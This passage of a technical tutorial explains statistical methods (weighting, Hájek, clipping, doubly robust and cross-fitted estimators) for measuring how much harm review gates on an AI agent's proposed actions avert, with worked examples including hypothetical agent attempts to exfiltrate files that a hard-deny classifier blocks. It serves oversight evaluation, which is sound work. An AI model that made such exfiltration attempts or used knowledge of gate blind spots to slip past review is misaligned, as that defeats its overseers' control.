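Even correct weights rarely add up to exactly the number of proposals. If the reviewer happened to approve 820 of the 2,000 risky proposals instead of 800, the weight of 2.5 would make them count as 2,050. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates of harmful and harmless proposals would then add up to 10,050, although the log contains only 10,000 proposals.

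The Hájek estimator, also called self-normalised, removes the discrepancy by dividing by the sum of the weights:

n · Σ [A·Y / e(X)] / Σ [A / e(X)],

where n is the number of proposals. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give a ten-case example of why this helps. All ten outcomes equal 1, nine cases have a 50% chance of being observed, and the tenth has a chance of 1 in 100,000. If the tenth case turns up, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average jumps to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate stays at 1, because the huge weight enters the denominator as well.

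The Hájek estimator is slightly biased, but *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on weights in survey experiments, shows that the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The estimator's variance is often smaller, particularly when cases with larger outcomes are less likely to be observed. A competent reviewer creates this pattern by approving dangerous proposals less often, so the Hájek estimator is the sensible default for a review log.

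When most outcomes are zero, the choice matters less. If the proposals and their potential harms are fixed and the reviewer's decisions are independent of each other, the variance of the Horvitz-Thompson total is

Σ [(1 − e(X)) / e(X)] · Y(1)².

In the example, the 80 harmful routine proposals contribute about 4 to this sum and the 400 harmful risky ones contribute 600, so the standard error is √604, or about 24.6 harms. The large-sample formula that Khan and Ugander derive for the Hájek estimator replaces Y(1) with its distance from the average harm, and gives a standard error of 23.5, only slightly lower. The difference would be larger if harm were measured in money and most actions caused some loss.

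The estimate of harm averted has the same standard error as the estimated total, because the analyst subtracts 236 harms that are recorded directly in the log. An estimate of 244 with a standard error of 25 gives a 95% interval from about 195 to 293. This interval is too narrow if one reviewer's mood affects a whole session of decisions, because those decisions are then not independent.

### How many executions the weighted log is worth

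Unequal weights waste data. A common summary is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each approved action. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, it equals the actual number of observations when all weights are equal, and the standard error shrinks with its square root. In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 13,420, so 8,400 approvals are worth about 7,450 equally weighted ones.

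If the reviewer approves only 1% of risky proposals, the expected number executed is 20, each with a weight of 100. The effective size falls to about 480, although the log still contains some 7,620 approvals. About four of the 20 risky executions would do harm. The estimate of total harm would be about 380 if three did and about 680 if six did, and its standard error is 199. There is also a nearly 2% chance that the reviewer approves none of the 400 harmful risky proposals, which would make the estimate about 80.

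A large effective size can be misleading. If every proposal is wrongly given an approval probability of 0.84, all weights are equal and the effective size is 8,400, the maximum, but the estimate misses 199 of the 480 harms. The correct weights give an effective size of 7,450, which also overstates how much information the log contains about harm, because five sixths of the estimated harm comes from 800 risky executions. It is worth counting executions separately for each kind of proposal that could do serious damage.

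### Clipping large weights

Analysts often clip the weights, which means capping them or, equivalently, raising every approval probability below some floor to that floor. Clipping reduces variance but adds bias. The table shows the results of different caps in the version of the example where 1% of risky proposals are approved and the true total is 480. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance into a typical distance from the true total.

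| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no clipping) | 480 | 199 | 199 |
| 80 | 400 | 159 | 178 |
| 50 | 280 | 100 | 223 |
| 20 | 160 | 40 | 322 |

A cap of 80 is about the best possible here and reduces the typical error by a tenth. A cap of 20 gives the worst estimate, even though it looks the most precise. Its usual 95% interval would run from about 80 to 240, far below the truth. Since harm is never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate. It reduces the weight of the proposals that reviewers approved least often, which are the ones review is supposed to catch, so a clipped estimate tends to understate the harm averted.

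Choosing the cap of 80 required knowing the correct answer. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (2018) proposes using the data to choose the trimming threshold, by weighing estimated bias against estimated variance. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) offers an alternative, a non-linear average designed for noisy probabilities and for weighted outcomes with occasional extreme values.

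Clipping can substantially change an estimate from real data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* estimates the effect of a school meal programme on children's body mass index. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate was −1.52 without clipping and −0.71 after clipping the probabilities to between 0.1 and 0.9. The Hájek estimates were −0.16 and −0.05 respectively, much closer to the estimates from other methods. An analyst who reports a clipped estimate should therefore report the unclipped one too.

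### Logged and estimated probabilities

The best source for e(X) is the reviewer itself, if it is a gate that approves at random with a probability the software can record. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, call this "perfect logging". Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities*, specifies what such a log has to contain in experiments whose assignment probabilities change as data arrive. A gate whose developers keep updating it is in much the same position. Translated to review, the requirements are:

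- The approval probability that the software actually used in its random draw, along with the decision and details of the draw. The software must compute this probability from information available before the decision.
- X as it stood at that moment, and the outcome once it is known.
- Any floor or ceiling on the probabilities, and the smallest and largest values that occurred.
- A rule, fixed in advance, for which proposals count towards the estimate.
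- The sample size at which the analyst will report a confidence interval. The interval loses its guarantee if someone watches the results and stops at a convenient point.

The weight should use the probability that a proposal runs, which is easy to get wrong. If a gate approves a proposal with probability 0.3 but users override half of its blocks, the proposal runs with probability 0.65, so a weight of 1/0.3 is more than twice as large as it should be. A gate's risk score is not an approval probability either. If the gate approves every proposal that scores below 0.7, a proposal with a score of 0.6 has an approval probability of 1.

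Saco suggests sorting proposals into bins by logged probability and comparing each bin's approval rate with its average logged probability. This check can catch large logging errors, but a log can pass it and still be wrong. For example, a log that recorded 0.84 for every proposal in the worked example would pass.

Saco also recommends setting any floor on approval probabilities before the random draw, because truncating weights afterwards generally changes the quantity being estimated. With a floor, a review gate lets through some proposals it would otherwise block, so a floor is acceptable only where the resulting harm is tolerable or an audit can contain it.

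Nobody can log a human reviewer's approval probability, so the analyst has to estimate it by fitting a model that predicts A from X. For a language-model gate, an engineer can estimate the probability by running the gate repeatedly on each proposal and counting approvals, provided the log kept the gate's inputs and the same version is still available. But three approvals in 100 runs are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the weight could be anywhere from about 12 to 160.

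Weighting by estimated approval probabilities can give a more precise answer than weighting by the true ones. If the reviewer happens to approve 820 of 2,000 risky proposals, the estimated probability of 0.41 makes those 820 count as exactly 2,000, whereas the true probability of 0.40 makes them count as 2,050. In the worked example, estimating the probability separately for each kind of proposal lowers the standard error from 24.6 to 22.0. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for probabilities estimated from past events. Using a longer history lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones.

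That benefit depends on a model that can represent how reviewers decide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports simulations in which both weighting estimators were nearly unbiased when the model for the probabilities was correct. When the model left out a non-linear relationship between the data and the real probabilities, the average errors were −0.76 for Horvitz-Thompson and −0.75 for Hájek, so dividing by the sum of the weights, as Hájek does, barely reduced this kind of bias.

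Estimated approval probabilities should at least be calibrated, meaning that they match actual approval rates. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes a standard fix, isotonic regression, which replaces the model's estimates with the best-fitting values that keep them in the same order. This may not be enough for weighting, because a small error in a low probability can change the weight a lot. Estimating 0.01 as 0.02, for example, halves the weight from 100 to 50. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) therefore calibrates the inverse weights directly. The balance check is still necessary, because a calibrated model can fail to distinguish between proposals. A model that assigns 0.84 to every proposal is perfectly calibrated if reviewers approved 84% of them, as they did here.

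### Estimating the harm under a new rule

The same log can answer questions about rules other than "execute everything". With π(X) as the new rule's approval probability, each case gets the ratio of its probability under the new rule to its probability under the old one:

- π(X) / e(X) if the old rule approved it,
- (1 − π(X)) / (1 − e(X)) if the old rule blocked it.

The estimated harm is the sum of the observed outcomes, each multiplied by its weight. If Y(0) is defined as zero, only approved actions contribute to this sum. The looser rule in the worked example approves 60% of risky proposals instead of 40%, so risky actions have a weight of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, while routine actions have a weight of 1. The estimate is 76 harms from routine actions plus 240 from risky ones, or 316, which equals the true expectation.

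If blocks can also lead to harm, the estimate needs the second weight too. In the earlier case, one block in twenty leads to harm, which gives 80 harms. Suppose 20 of them follow routine blocks and 60 follow risky ones. Under the looser rule, risky blocks have a weight of 0.40/0.60, so the 60 harms that follow them count as 40, and the expected number of harms after blocks falls from 80 to 60.

Dudík and colleagues use this ratio to evaluate decisions such as which advertisement to show. If the new rule is stricter on every kind of proposal, no approved action has a weight above 1. A looser rule has weights above 1, and its estimate becomes less precise as the rule moves further from the old one. For the rule that approves 60% of risky proposals, the standard error is about 15 harms, compared with 25 for executing everything. A log can therefore provide enough evidence to support loosening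 a gate modestly, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing it.

When a decision changes what the agent proposes next, the analyst has to multiply ratios over successive steps, and the variance grows quickly.

### Correct on the log, wrong about the alternatives

A system that learns from its own log can appear accurate while its predictions about the actions it rarely takes get worse. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, demonstrate this for online conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around each prediction and uses each outcome to widen or narrow later ranges, so that a chosen share of them contain the true value. A gate could use this method to predict how much damage a command might do, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. If the gate adjusts those ranges using only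 approved commands, the 90% rate may not hold for blocked commands.

Qiao and colleagues simulated 20,000 decisions between two actions, making the actions' outcomes increasingly different. On the logged outcomes, the standard method's ranges stayed within a small fraction of a percentage point of their 90% target throughout. The researchers also checked how often each action's range would have contained the outcome if the system had chosen that action every time. In their main comparison, the worse of the two actions missed the target by 25 percentage points. In a more extreme case, where an action's probability could be as low as 0.001, the ranges would have contained the outcome only about 42% of the time. They also prove that this gap need not shrink as the log grows.

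To correct this, the researchers divide each observed error by the probability of the action the system took, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In the main comparison, this cut the gap from 25 points to 1.7. The method depends on knowing those probabilities, and when the researchers used equal probabilities for both actions instead of the true ones, the gap returned to 25 points.

Most of the large gains came from simulations built to have strong selection. On logged recommendations from an online fashion retailer, the standard method was within about 2.5 points of its target, and weighting made little difference. On one of the two retail datasets, using wrong probabilities increased the weighted method's gap from the target from under 3 points to 23. With the same wrong probabilities, a version that also used a model of the outcomes had a gap of only 3.7 points.

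## Predicting the missing outcomes and combining prediction with weighting

Instead of weighting the approved actions, an analyst can use their outcomes to predict what the blocked actions would have done. This requires a model of which actions do harm, whereas weighting requires a model of how the reviewer decides. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods, so an error in one model does not bias the estimate if the other model is correct.

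### The outcome-model estimator

The analyst fits a model that predicts harm from the logged information X, using only approved actions, and then applies it to every proposal, including the blocked ones. The sum of the predictions,

Σ m(X),

estimates the harm from executing everything. Machine-learning papers call this the direct method, and statisticians call it regression adjustment or imputation. To estimate the harm averted, the analyst adds up the predictions for blocked proposals only. For a changed rule, each prediction counts π(X) times, where π(X) is the new rule's approval probability. Both versions set the harm after a block to zero.

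In the worked example, the predictions again add up to 480 harms for all proposals and 244 for the blocked ones. Prediction and weighting are equivalent here because there are only two kinds of proposal, each with its own estimated harm rate. Multiplying 2,000 risky proposals by 0.20 gives 400 harms, and so does counting 160 observed harms 2.5 times each. The two methods give different estimates when X is so detailed that hardly any two proposals match, which is normal when X contains text. The outcome model then has to generalise, for example from deletions in a temporary directory to deletions elsewhere. Its estimates are usually more precise than weighted ones, because no single approved action has to represent 100 blocked ones, but they are accurate only if the model generalises well.

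### Extrapolation to rarely approved actions

Suppose a log records a risk score from 1 to 5 for each command, with 1,000 commands at each score. The true harm rate doubles with each point, from 1% at score 1 to 16% at score 5. The reviewer approves every command with a score of 3 or lower, but only five commands at score 4 and five at score 5.

A straight line fitted to the approved actions will probably satisfy an analyst, because up to score 3 it stays within 0.4 percentage points of the true rates, a gap that chance could easily explain. But at score 5 it predicts a harm rate of about 7%, or 71 harms among 1,000 commands that would actually have caused 160. The usual 95% interval for that prediction, about 5% to 9%, doesn't reveal the error because it accounts for chance variation in the data but not for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape.

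Weighting would do no better here, but its failure would be obvious. Each of the five approved commands at score 5 would have a weight of 200, so the estimate for that score would be 0 harms if none did damage, 200 if one did and 400 if two did. The analyst can expose the same weakness in an outcome model by fitting several models of different shapes. A curve that doubles with each point of the score fits the approved actions about as well as the line does, but predicts more than twice as much harm at score 5. If models that fit equally well disagree about the blocked proposals, the log is not enough to determine how much harm those proposals would have done.

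A test on real data also produced an estimate that was stable but wrong. Dudík and colleagues used records from a search engine that chose which type of result to show first, and estimated how well the existing selection rule performed. They knew the correct answer because that rule had produced the records. The outcome model's estimate was 21% too high but varied by only about 1% across ten separate test sets. The weighted estimate varied by about 4% but was within 1% of the truth on average, so choosing the method with the more stable estimates would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

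Dudík and colleagues explain that an analyst typically fits the outcome model without considering the rule being evaluated, so the model may be most accurate on the cases that matter least for evaluating that rule. In a review log, most approved actions are routine, so a model can have a low average error by predicting those well even if it gets the few approved dangerous ones wrong.

### Adding a weighted correction

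The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses weighted approved actions to correct them. It is the average over all proposals of

m(X) + (A / e(X))·(Y − m(X)).

For a blocked proposal, A is 0, so only the prediction remains. For an approved proposal, the analyst adds the observed outcome minus the prediction, multiplied by 1/e(X) so that this error also represents the errors on similar blocked proposals. The analyst then averages the results over all proposals and multiplies by the number of proposals to estimate the total harm from executing everything. Subtracting the harm already observed gives the estimated harm averted.

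The table shows the estimate for the worked example under four combinations of outcome and approval models. The wrong outcome model predicts the overall harm rate of 2.81% for every proposal, and the wrong approval model gives every proposal the overall approval rate of 0.84.

| Outcome model | Approval model | Sum of predictions | Correction | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 480 | 0 | 480 |
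| Wrong (2.81% for all) | Right | 281 | +199 | 480 |
| Right | Wrong (0.84 for all) | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Wrong (2.81% for all) | Wrong (0.84 for all) | 281 | 0 | 281 |

In the second row, the outcome model predicts 213.5 harms among approved routine actions, but only 76 occurred. Dividing the difference of −137.5 by 0.95 gives a correction of −145. The model predicts 22.5 harms among approved risky actions, but 160 occurred, and dividing that difference by 0.40 gives a correction of +344. Together, the corrections add 199 harms to the model's original total of 281, giving the correct total of 480.

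In the third row, the wrong weights don't bias the estimate because the right outcome model's errors cancel out within each kind of proposal, and they still cancel when every error is multiplied by 1/0.84.

The correction can therefore be zero even when the outcome model is wrong. In the last row, the model predicts too much harm for routine actions and too little for risky ones, and equal weights make these errors cancel exactly. The analyst would see two methods agree on 281. Checking routine and risky actions separately would reveal the errors, because the model predicted 137.5 fewer harms than the 160 that occurred among approved risky actions.

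### Why the bias is a product of two errors

The analyst's models ê(X) and m̂(X) estimate the true approval probability e(X) and harm rate m(X). The calculation below is for proposals with the same X.

1. The reviewer approves a share e(X) of them, and the average error on those is m(X) − m̂(X), so the average of the estimator is m̂(X) + [e(X)/ê(X)]·[m(X) − m̂(X)]. This step uses unconfoundedness, because it assumes that approved proposals do harm at the same rate as all proposals with that X.
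2. Subtracting the true rate m(X) leaves the bias, [1 − e(X)/ê(X)]·[m̂(X) − m(X)].

The total bias is the average of this product over all proposals. It is zero if ê equals e everywhere or m̂ equals m everywhere. Dudík and colleagues derive the same product for decision rules in general, treating the fitted models as fixed.

The doubly robust estimate can therefore be close to the truth even when the approval probabilities and the predictions are both moderately wrong. Suppose the analyst puts the approval probability for risky proposals at 0.44 instead of 0.40 and their harm rate at 0.18 instead of 0.20. The true number of harms from risky proposals is 400, but weighting alone would give 364 and prediction alone would give 360. The doubly robust estimate is 360 + (160 − 144)/0.44, or about 396.

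The correction can also make the estimate worse than the outcome model's prediction alone. If the true approval probability e is 0.02 and the analyst's model estimates it as ê = 0.005, then 1 − e/ê is −3, and the doubly robust estimate for those proposals has three times the outcome model's error, in the opposite direction. The danger comes from underestimating approval probabilities, because the multiplier grows in size without limit as ê approaches zero.

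### The gain in precision

A reasonable outcome model reduces the variance even when the approval probabilities are right and weighting alone is therefore unbiased. If the outcome model was fitted on separate data, Y(1) − m̂(X) replaces Y(1) in the variance formula for the Horvitz-Thompson total. In the worked example, this lowers the standard error from 24.6 harms to 22.0. The improvement is modest because the model predicts the same 20% chance of harm for every risky proposal, which doesn't distinguish the fifth that will cause harm from the rest.

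Dudík and colleagues found a gain of similar size in an experiment with the same structure as a review log. They took records of visits to an internet portal by about four million users and simulated hiding some users' visit counts, with known probabilities. They then estimated the average number of visits across all users. Compared with weighting alone, the doubly robust estimator reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average, and it helped most when the sample was small.

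### Cross-fitting

The argument about bias assumes that m̂ is fixed before the analyst looks at the data used for the correction. If the analyst uses the same approved actions to fit the model and to measure its errors, the errors will look too small. In the extreme case, a flexible model fits the outcome of every approved action exactly, so Y − m̂(X) is zero for all of them. The correction is then zero, and the "doubly robust" estimate is the outcome model's prediction for the blocked proposals.

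Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data:

1. Divide the log at random into several parts, say five. Keep all proposals from one session in the same part, because commands from one session often resemble each other.
2. Set one part aside and fit both models, m̂ and ê, on the other four. Only approved actions are useful for m̂, but ê needs blocked proposals too.
3. For each proposal in the part set aside, calculate m̂(X) + (A/ê(X))·(Y − m̂(X)).
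4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each part has had its turn, so that every proposal has a value from models that never used it.
5. Average all the values. Their spread gives a standard error, which should allow for related proposals within a session.

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, split the data in half. They fit the outcome model on one half and evaluate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

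When harm is rare, splitting the data takes some care. If reviewers approved only 20 risky proposals and four did harm, a random split could put three of those four in the same part. The model for that part, which is trained on the other parts, would have only one example of a harmful action. Spreading the observed harms evenly across the parts helps, but it doesn't increase their number.

### What a second model cannot fix

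"Doubly robust" refers to errors in the two models. It gives no protection if the assumptions that both models share are false.

In the variant of the worked example where the reviewer knows which risky proposals target a live system but the log doesn't record it, both models can fit the log perfectly. The doubly robust estimate is again 480, but executing every proposal would have caused 680 harms. Step 1 of the bias calculation used m(X) as the harm rate for both approved actions and all proposals with the same X, but here those two rates differ.

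The correction also fails without overlap. If the reviewer had blocked all 2,000 risky proposals, there would be no prediction errors to measure for them. An outcome model fitted only on routine actions might predict a 1% harm rate for everything, giving 100 harms instead of 480. The formula would add a correction of zero, which the analyst might mistake for evidence that the model's estimate was right.

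### Limiting the effect of large weights

If the reviewer approves 1% of risky proposals instead of 40%, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 178 harms even when the outcome model is correct, compared with 199 for weighting alone. The remaining uncertainty comes from about 20 executions, each with a weight of 100. Several variants of the estimator rely less on such heavily weighted cases but introduce some bias.

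The SWITCH estimator of Wang and colleagues chooses a method for each proposal according to its weight. With w = π(X)/e(X) for an approval, the rule is:

- if w is at most a threshold τ, use weighting or the doubly robust formula;
- if w is above τ, use the outcome model's prediction alone.

A threshold of zero gives the pure outcome model, and a very high one gives the ordinary weighted or doubly robust estimator. Wang and colleagues choose τ by minimising the estimated variance plus the square of a worst-case bias, which is the bias that would result if the outcome model were as wrong as possible for every proposal above the threshold.

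This rule is cautious, and in the 1% example it would not switch to the outcome model. Using the model for all 2,000 risky proposals could in principle cause an error of 2,000 harms, far more than the standard error of 178. The caution is justified if the outcome model is fitted to the same log. For example, a model with a single harm rate for all approved actions would estimate that rate at about 1% and predict 21 harms from the risky proposals instead of 400.

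Shrinkage keeps the correction for every approved action but reduces its weight. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two formulas for the reduced weight, each with an adjustable constant λ:

- pessimistic shrinkage, min(λ, w), which is ordinary clipping;
- optimistic shrinkage, λw/(w² + λ), which comes from an error bound that becomes tighter as the outcome model improves.

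Both formulas give the pure outcome model when λ is zero and the full doubly robust estimator as λ grows, but they treat very large weights differently. With λ at 1,000, the optimistic formula leaves a weight of 2.5 almost unchanged but reduces a weight of 100 to about 9 and a weight of 1,000 to about 1. A command of a type that reviewers almost never approve would then get less weight than a routine one. This is reasonable if the outcome model predicts the harm from such commands well, but reviewers' rare approvals are often the only evidence of whether it does.

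Clipping biases a doubly robust estimator less than a purely weighted one, because the outcome model makes up for what the smaller weights leave out. In the 1% example, a cap of 20 reduced the average weighted estimate from 480 to 160. Suppose the analyst has learned the 20% harm rate from an earlier period when reviewers were more lenient, and that the rate still applies. A doubly robust estimate with the same cap then averages 480, with a standard error of only 36. If the outcome model instead predicts 1% for everything, the average is about 177, close to the 160 from weighting alone. The large gain in precision comes from the outside information about risky actions, so the estimate can be trusted only as far as that information can.

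### Comparisons of estimators

Most comparisons of these estimators use classification datasets in which the researchers know the correct label for every case. They simulate a rule that picks one label per case, reveal only whether that label was correct, and test how well each estimator predicts the accuracy of a different rule. The researchers can check each estimate against the true accuracy, but they can't test the effect of decisions based on information missing from the logs, because the simulated rule uses only recorded features.

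On ten such datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the doubly robust version of SWITCH performed best overall, and its advantage grew when they added noise to the outcomes. The ordinary doubly robust estimator usually performed better than weighting but sometimes much worse than the outcome model. On one dataset, the outcome model did well with few cases but worse relative to the other estimators as the sample grew, because its variance was small from the start and its bias remained.

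They also proved that if cases rarely repeat and no reliable outcome model is available, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of weighting or the doubly robust estimator by more than a constant factor. Logs of free-text commands are close to this situation. When a few distinct cases recur often, simple averages for each case work well and plain weighting is inefficient. For the simplest such setting, with no information about individual cases, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that a form of SWITCH is the best possible up to a constant factor.

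Su and colleagues compared two types of shrinkage, clipping and optimistic shrinkage, in 108 conditions based on nine datasets. With a conventionally trained outcome model and the best λ for each condition, clipping was significantly better in 58 conditions and optimistic shrinkage in 28. The best way to train the outcome model depended on the estimator. Giving cases with large weights more influence during training helped most when the analyst then shrank those weights in the correction.

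Choosing λ from the data was harder. A selection method that added a safety margin to the estimated bias did best when outcomes were deterministic but did much worse when they were noisy. Su and colleagues therefore recommend the version without the margin. Review logs are more like the noisy condition, because two commands that look identical in the log can have different consequences.

A cross-fitted doubly robust estimate is a reasonable starting point, though none of this shows that one estimator is always the right choice. The weighted and outcome-model estimates should be reported alongside it. If the three differ greatly, at least one model is wrong or the weights are too unstable to be useful.

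### Judgements of blocked actions as substitute data

An expert or a language model can look at a blocked command and estimate the harm it would have done. Researchers call this judgement a counterfactual annotation. Getting one is easier than running the command, and it may draw on knowledge that a model could not learn from the log. But the annotation can be wrong, and treating it as an observed outcome carries its errors into the estimate of oversight's effect.

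*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared using annotations of unknown quality to train the outcome model of a doubly robust estimator, using them in its weighted correction, and doing both. If the analyst knows the approval probabilities and overlap holds, using the annotations only to train the outcome model keeps the estimate unbiased, even when they are systematically wrong. The other two options pass the annotations' bias on to the estimate.

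In the worked example, suppose a language model assigns each of the 1,200 blocked risky proposals a 50% chance of harm, when the true rate is 20%, and its annotations of routine proposals are accurate. An outcome model trained on these annotations and the outcomes of the 800 approved risky actions predicts a harm rate of (160 + 600)/2,000, or 38%, for risky proposals. It therefore predicts 80 + 760 = 840 harms across all proposals. For the approved risky actions, it predicts 304 harms when there were 160. Dividing the difference of −144 by the approval rate of 0.40 gives a correction of −360, which brings the estimate to the true total of 480. If the correction also treats the annotations as outcomes and gives them the same weight as real ones, the estimate stays at 840.

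Mandyam and colleagues also tested simply adding annotated cases to the log as extra rows. In a small simulation with perfectly accurate annotations, the typical error was 0.317, compared with 0.108 for a doubly robust estimator that used no annotations. The extra rows changed the mix of cases. In a review log, an analyst who annotated every blocked proposal and added it as a new row would count blocked proposals twice and overstate the share of proposals that are dangerous.

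In simulations of a walking-reminder app and of sepsis treatment, the safe version had the lowest error or close to it, whether the annotations were good or bad. Systematic bias in the annotations hurt the other versions much more than random noise did.

A further test used hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. Mandyam and colleagues used data on patients without kidney disease to estimate how often the dosing for patients with kidney disease would bring potassium into the normal range. OpenAI's o1 model predicted what other doses would have done. With 100 of these annotations, the safe version had the lowest error of all the methods. Its error fell as the number of annotations grew and then levelled off, while the errors of the versions that used annotations in the correction stayed high. Some of each method's error may arise because the correct answer came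 from a different group of patients, whose kidneys handle potassium differently.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the approval probabilities, which is realistic for a gate that randomises and records them but not for a human reviewer. If the analyst in the example used 0.44 instead of 0.40 for risky proposals, the correction would be too small and the estimate would be 513. Mandyam and colleagues confirm that all their versions become biased when the probabilities are wrong. For commands that reviewers never approve, there is no correction, and the estimate relies entirely on the annotations and the model.

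### Expert guesses about outcomes nobody observed

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far expert judgements can differ from predictions based on observed outcomes. The study covered 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in most cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

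A neural network trained only on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes performed well on that group. For the other patients, its predicted chances of recovery were generally much higher than the experts' average estimates, with a mean difference of 41 percentage points. When Shen and colleagues trained the network to follow the experts closely, the difference fell to 5 points. The network still ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well, scoring 0.884 compared with 0.882 before, where 1 is perfect. But its probabilities for those patients became far too low. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from predicting 50% for every patient.

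These two networks would give completely different estimates of harm averted, even though they look interchangeable when judged only by how well they rank observed cases. The estimates differ because each is a sum of predicted probabilities for unobserved cases. The analyst should therefore compare an outcome model's predicted harm rates with actual rates, as well as checking how well it ranks approved actions.

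The 41-point difference doesn't show whether the network or the experts were closer to the truth. The experts may have been too pessimistic, in the same way as the doctors who withdrew treatment. The network may have extrapolated badly, or the doctors may have responded to signs missing from the network's inputs. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the expert guesses as a reference point and do not claim to know the true chances.

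Unlike Mandyam and colleagues, Shen and colleagues add no weighted correction based on real outcomes. Such a correction would have required the doctors' decisions to depend only on recorded information, and they consider assumptions of that kind hard to justify here. In a review log, too, annotations cannot make up for a decisive fact that is missing from the log and unknown to the annotator.

Annotators can be tested on cases with known outcomes. Mandyam and colleagues compared o1's predictions with laboratory results for the doses that patients had actually received, and found that the two largely agreed. An organisation could ask its annotators to judge a random sample of approved commands along with the blocked ones, without telling them which ran or what happened. If they judge 50% of the risky approved commands to be harmful but only 20% did harm, they probably overestimate the harm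 from blocked commands too. Accurate judgements of approved commands would be weaker evidence of accuracy on blocked commands that resemble none of them.

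## When the rule never approves some kinds of action

Some review rules prohibit certain actions absolutely. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. Anthropic calls such prohibitions "hard denies", and organisations can add their own. A fixed threshold likewise blocks every proposal that scores above it. The approval probability e(X) is zero for all these proposals, so the logs contain no approved cases of them to use in weighting or a doubly robust correction.

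Suppose the agent in the worked example tries 100 times to send files to an outside server, in addition to its 10,000 proposals, and a hard-deny rule blocks every attempt. The weighted estimate of harm averted is still 244, as if the 100 attempts were harmless. If all of them would have leaked something important, the correct number would be 344.

Outcomes for such actions sometimes exist elsewhere, because a user can leave auto mode or type the command by hand, and the classifier can fail to recognise an attempt. Neither group is a good substitute for the blocked attempts, because users probably override the rule for commands they have reason to trust, and the attempts the classifier misses are likely to be the ones that looked like something else.

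### Stricter rules and looser rules

The log is much more useful for evaluating a stricter rule than a looser one. The earlier example has 1,000 commands at each risk score from 1 to 5, and here a fixed gate approves every command scored 3 or lower.

| Risk score | Decision | Harms in the log | Harms if executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Approve | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | Approve | 40 | 40 |
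| 4 | Block | No outcomes | 80 |
| 5 | Block | No outcomes | 160 |

The log contains 70 harms. A stricter gate that also blocked score 3 would have approved only commands whose outcomes are in the log, so the analyst can count its 30 harms directly, without weights or an outcome model. A looser gate that also approved score 4 would have let through 1,000 commands that never ran. It would have caused 150 harms in total, but the analyst can't get that number from the log.

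The direct count works for a stopping gate, where a block ends the episode, if the analyst cuts each session off at the first newly blocked command. If a session ran commands with scores 1, 3 and 2, the stricter gate would have blocked the second command and ended the session, so the count should also exclude any harm from the third. With a retry gate, the agent would have continued after the block with proposals that the log does not contain. Loosening a stopping gate creates a similar gap, because the session would continue past the newly approved command and the log does not contain what the agent would have proposed next.

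*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of research on tool use by agents, discusses gates that decide whether an agent loads a skill. It says that before using a log to evaluate such a gate, an analyst should state whether the log covers both loading and not loading, and whether the agent's later behaviour would still follow the specified policy.

Even for a stricter gate, the count covers only the harm from executed actions. The log does not show what happens after a block at score 3, so the analyst cannot tell how much useful work the 1,000 extra blocks would delay.

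### Comparing rules that share a prohibition

A hard-deny rule is less of a problem when comparing two rules that both contain it. In the extended worked example, approving 60% of risky proposals instead of 40% raises the expected harm from 236 to 316. That increase of 80 does not depend on what the 100 blocked attempts would have done, because neither rule executes them. Their outcomes do affect the estimate of harm averted by review, which compares the present rule with executing everything.

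Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies this cancellation for agents that choose between tools. Li points out that permission to use a tool does not guarantee overlap, since the logging rule may never have used that tool. In one experiment, the logging rule never used three of eleven tools. Li reported the performance of any rule that relied on those tools as unknown instead of predicting it.

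An analyst can know the difference in performance between two rules without knowing how well either one performs. If both rules choose the same untried tool for the same request, its unknown outcome adds equally to both totals and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The remaining uncertainty is proportional to how often the rules differ on untried actions. A gate that approved a random tenth of the score-4 commands could therefore add between 0 and 100 expected harms, compared with between 0 and 1,000 for a gate that approved them all.

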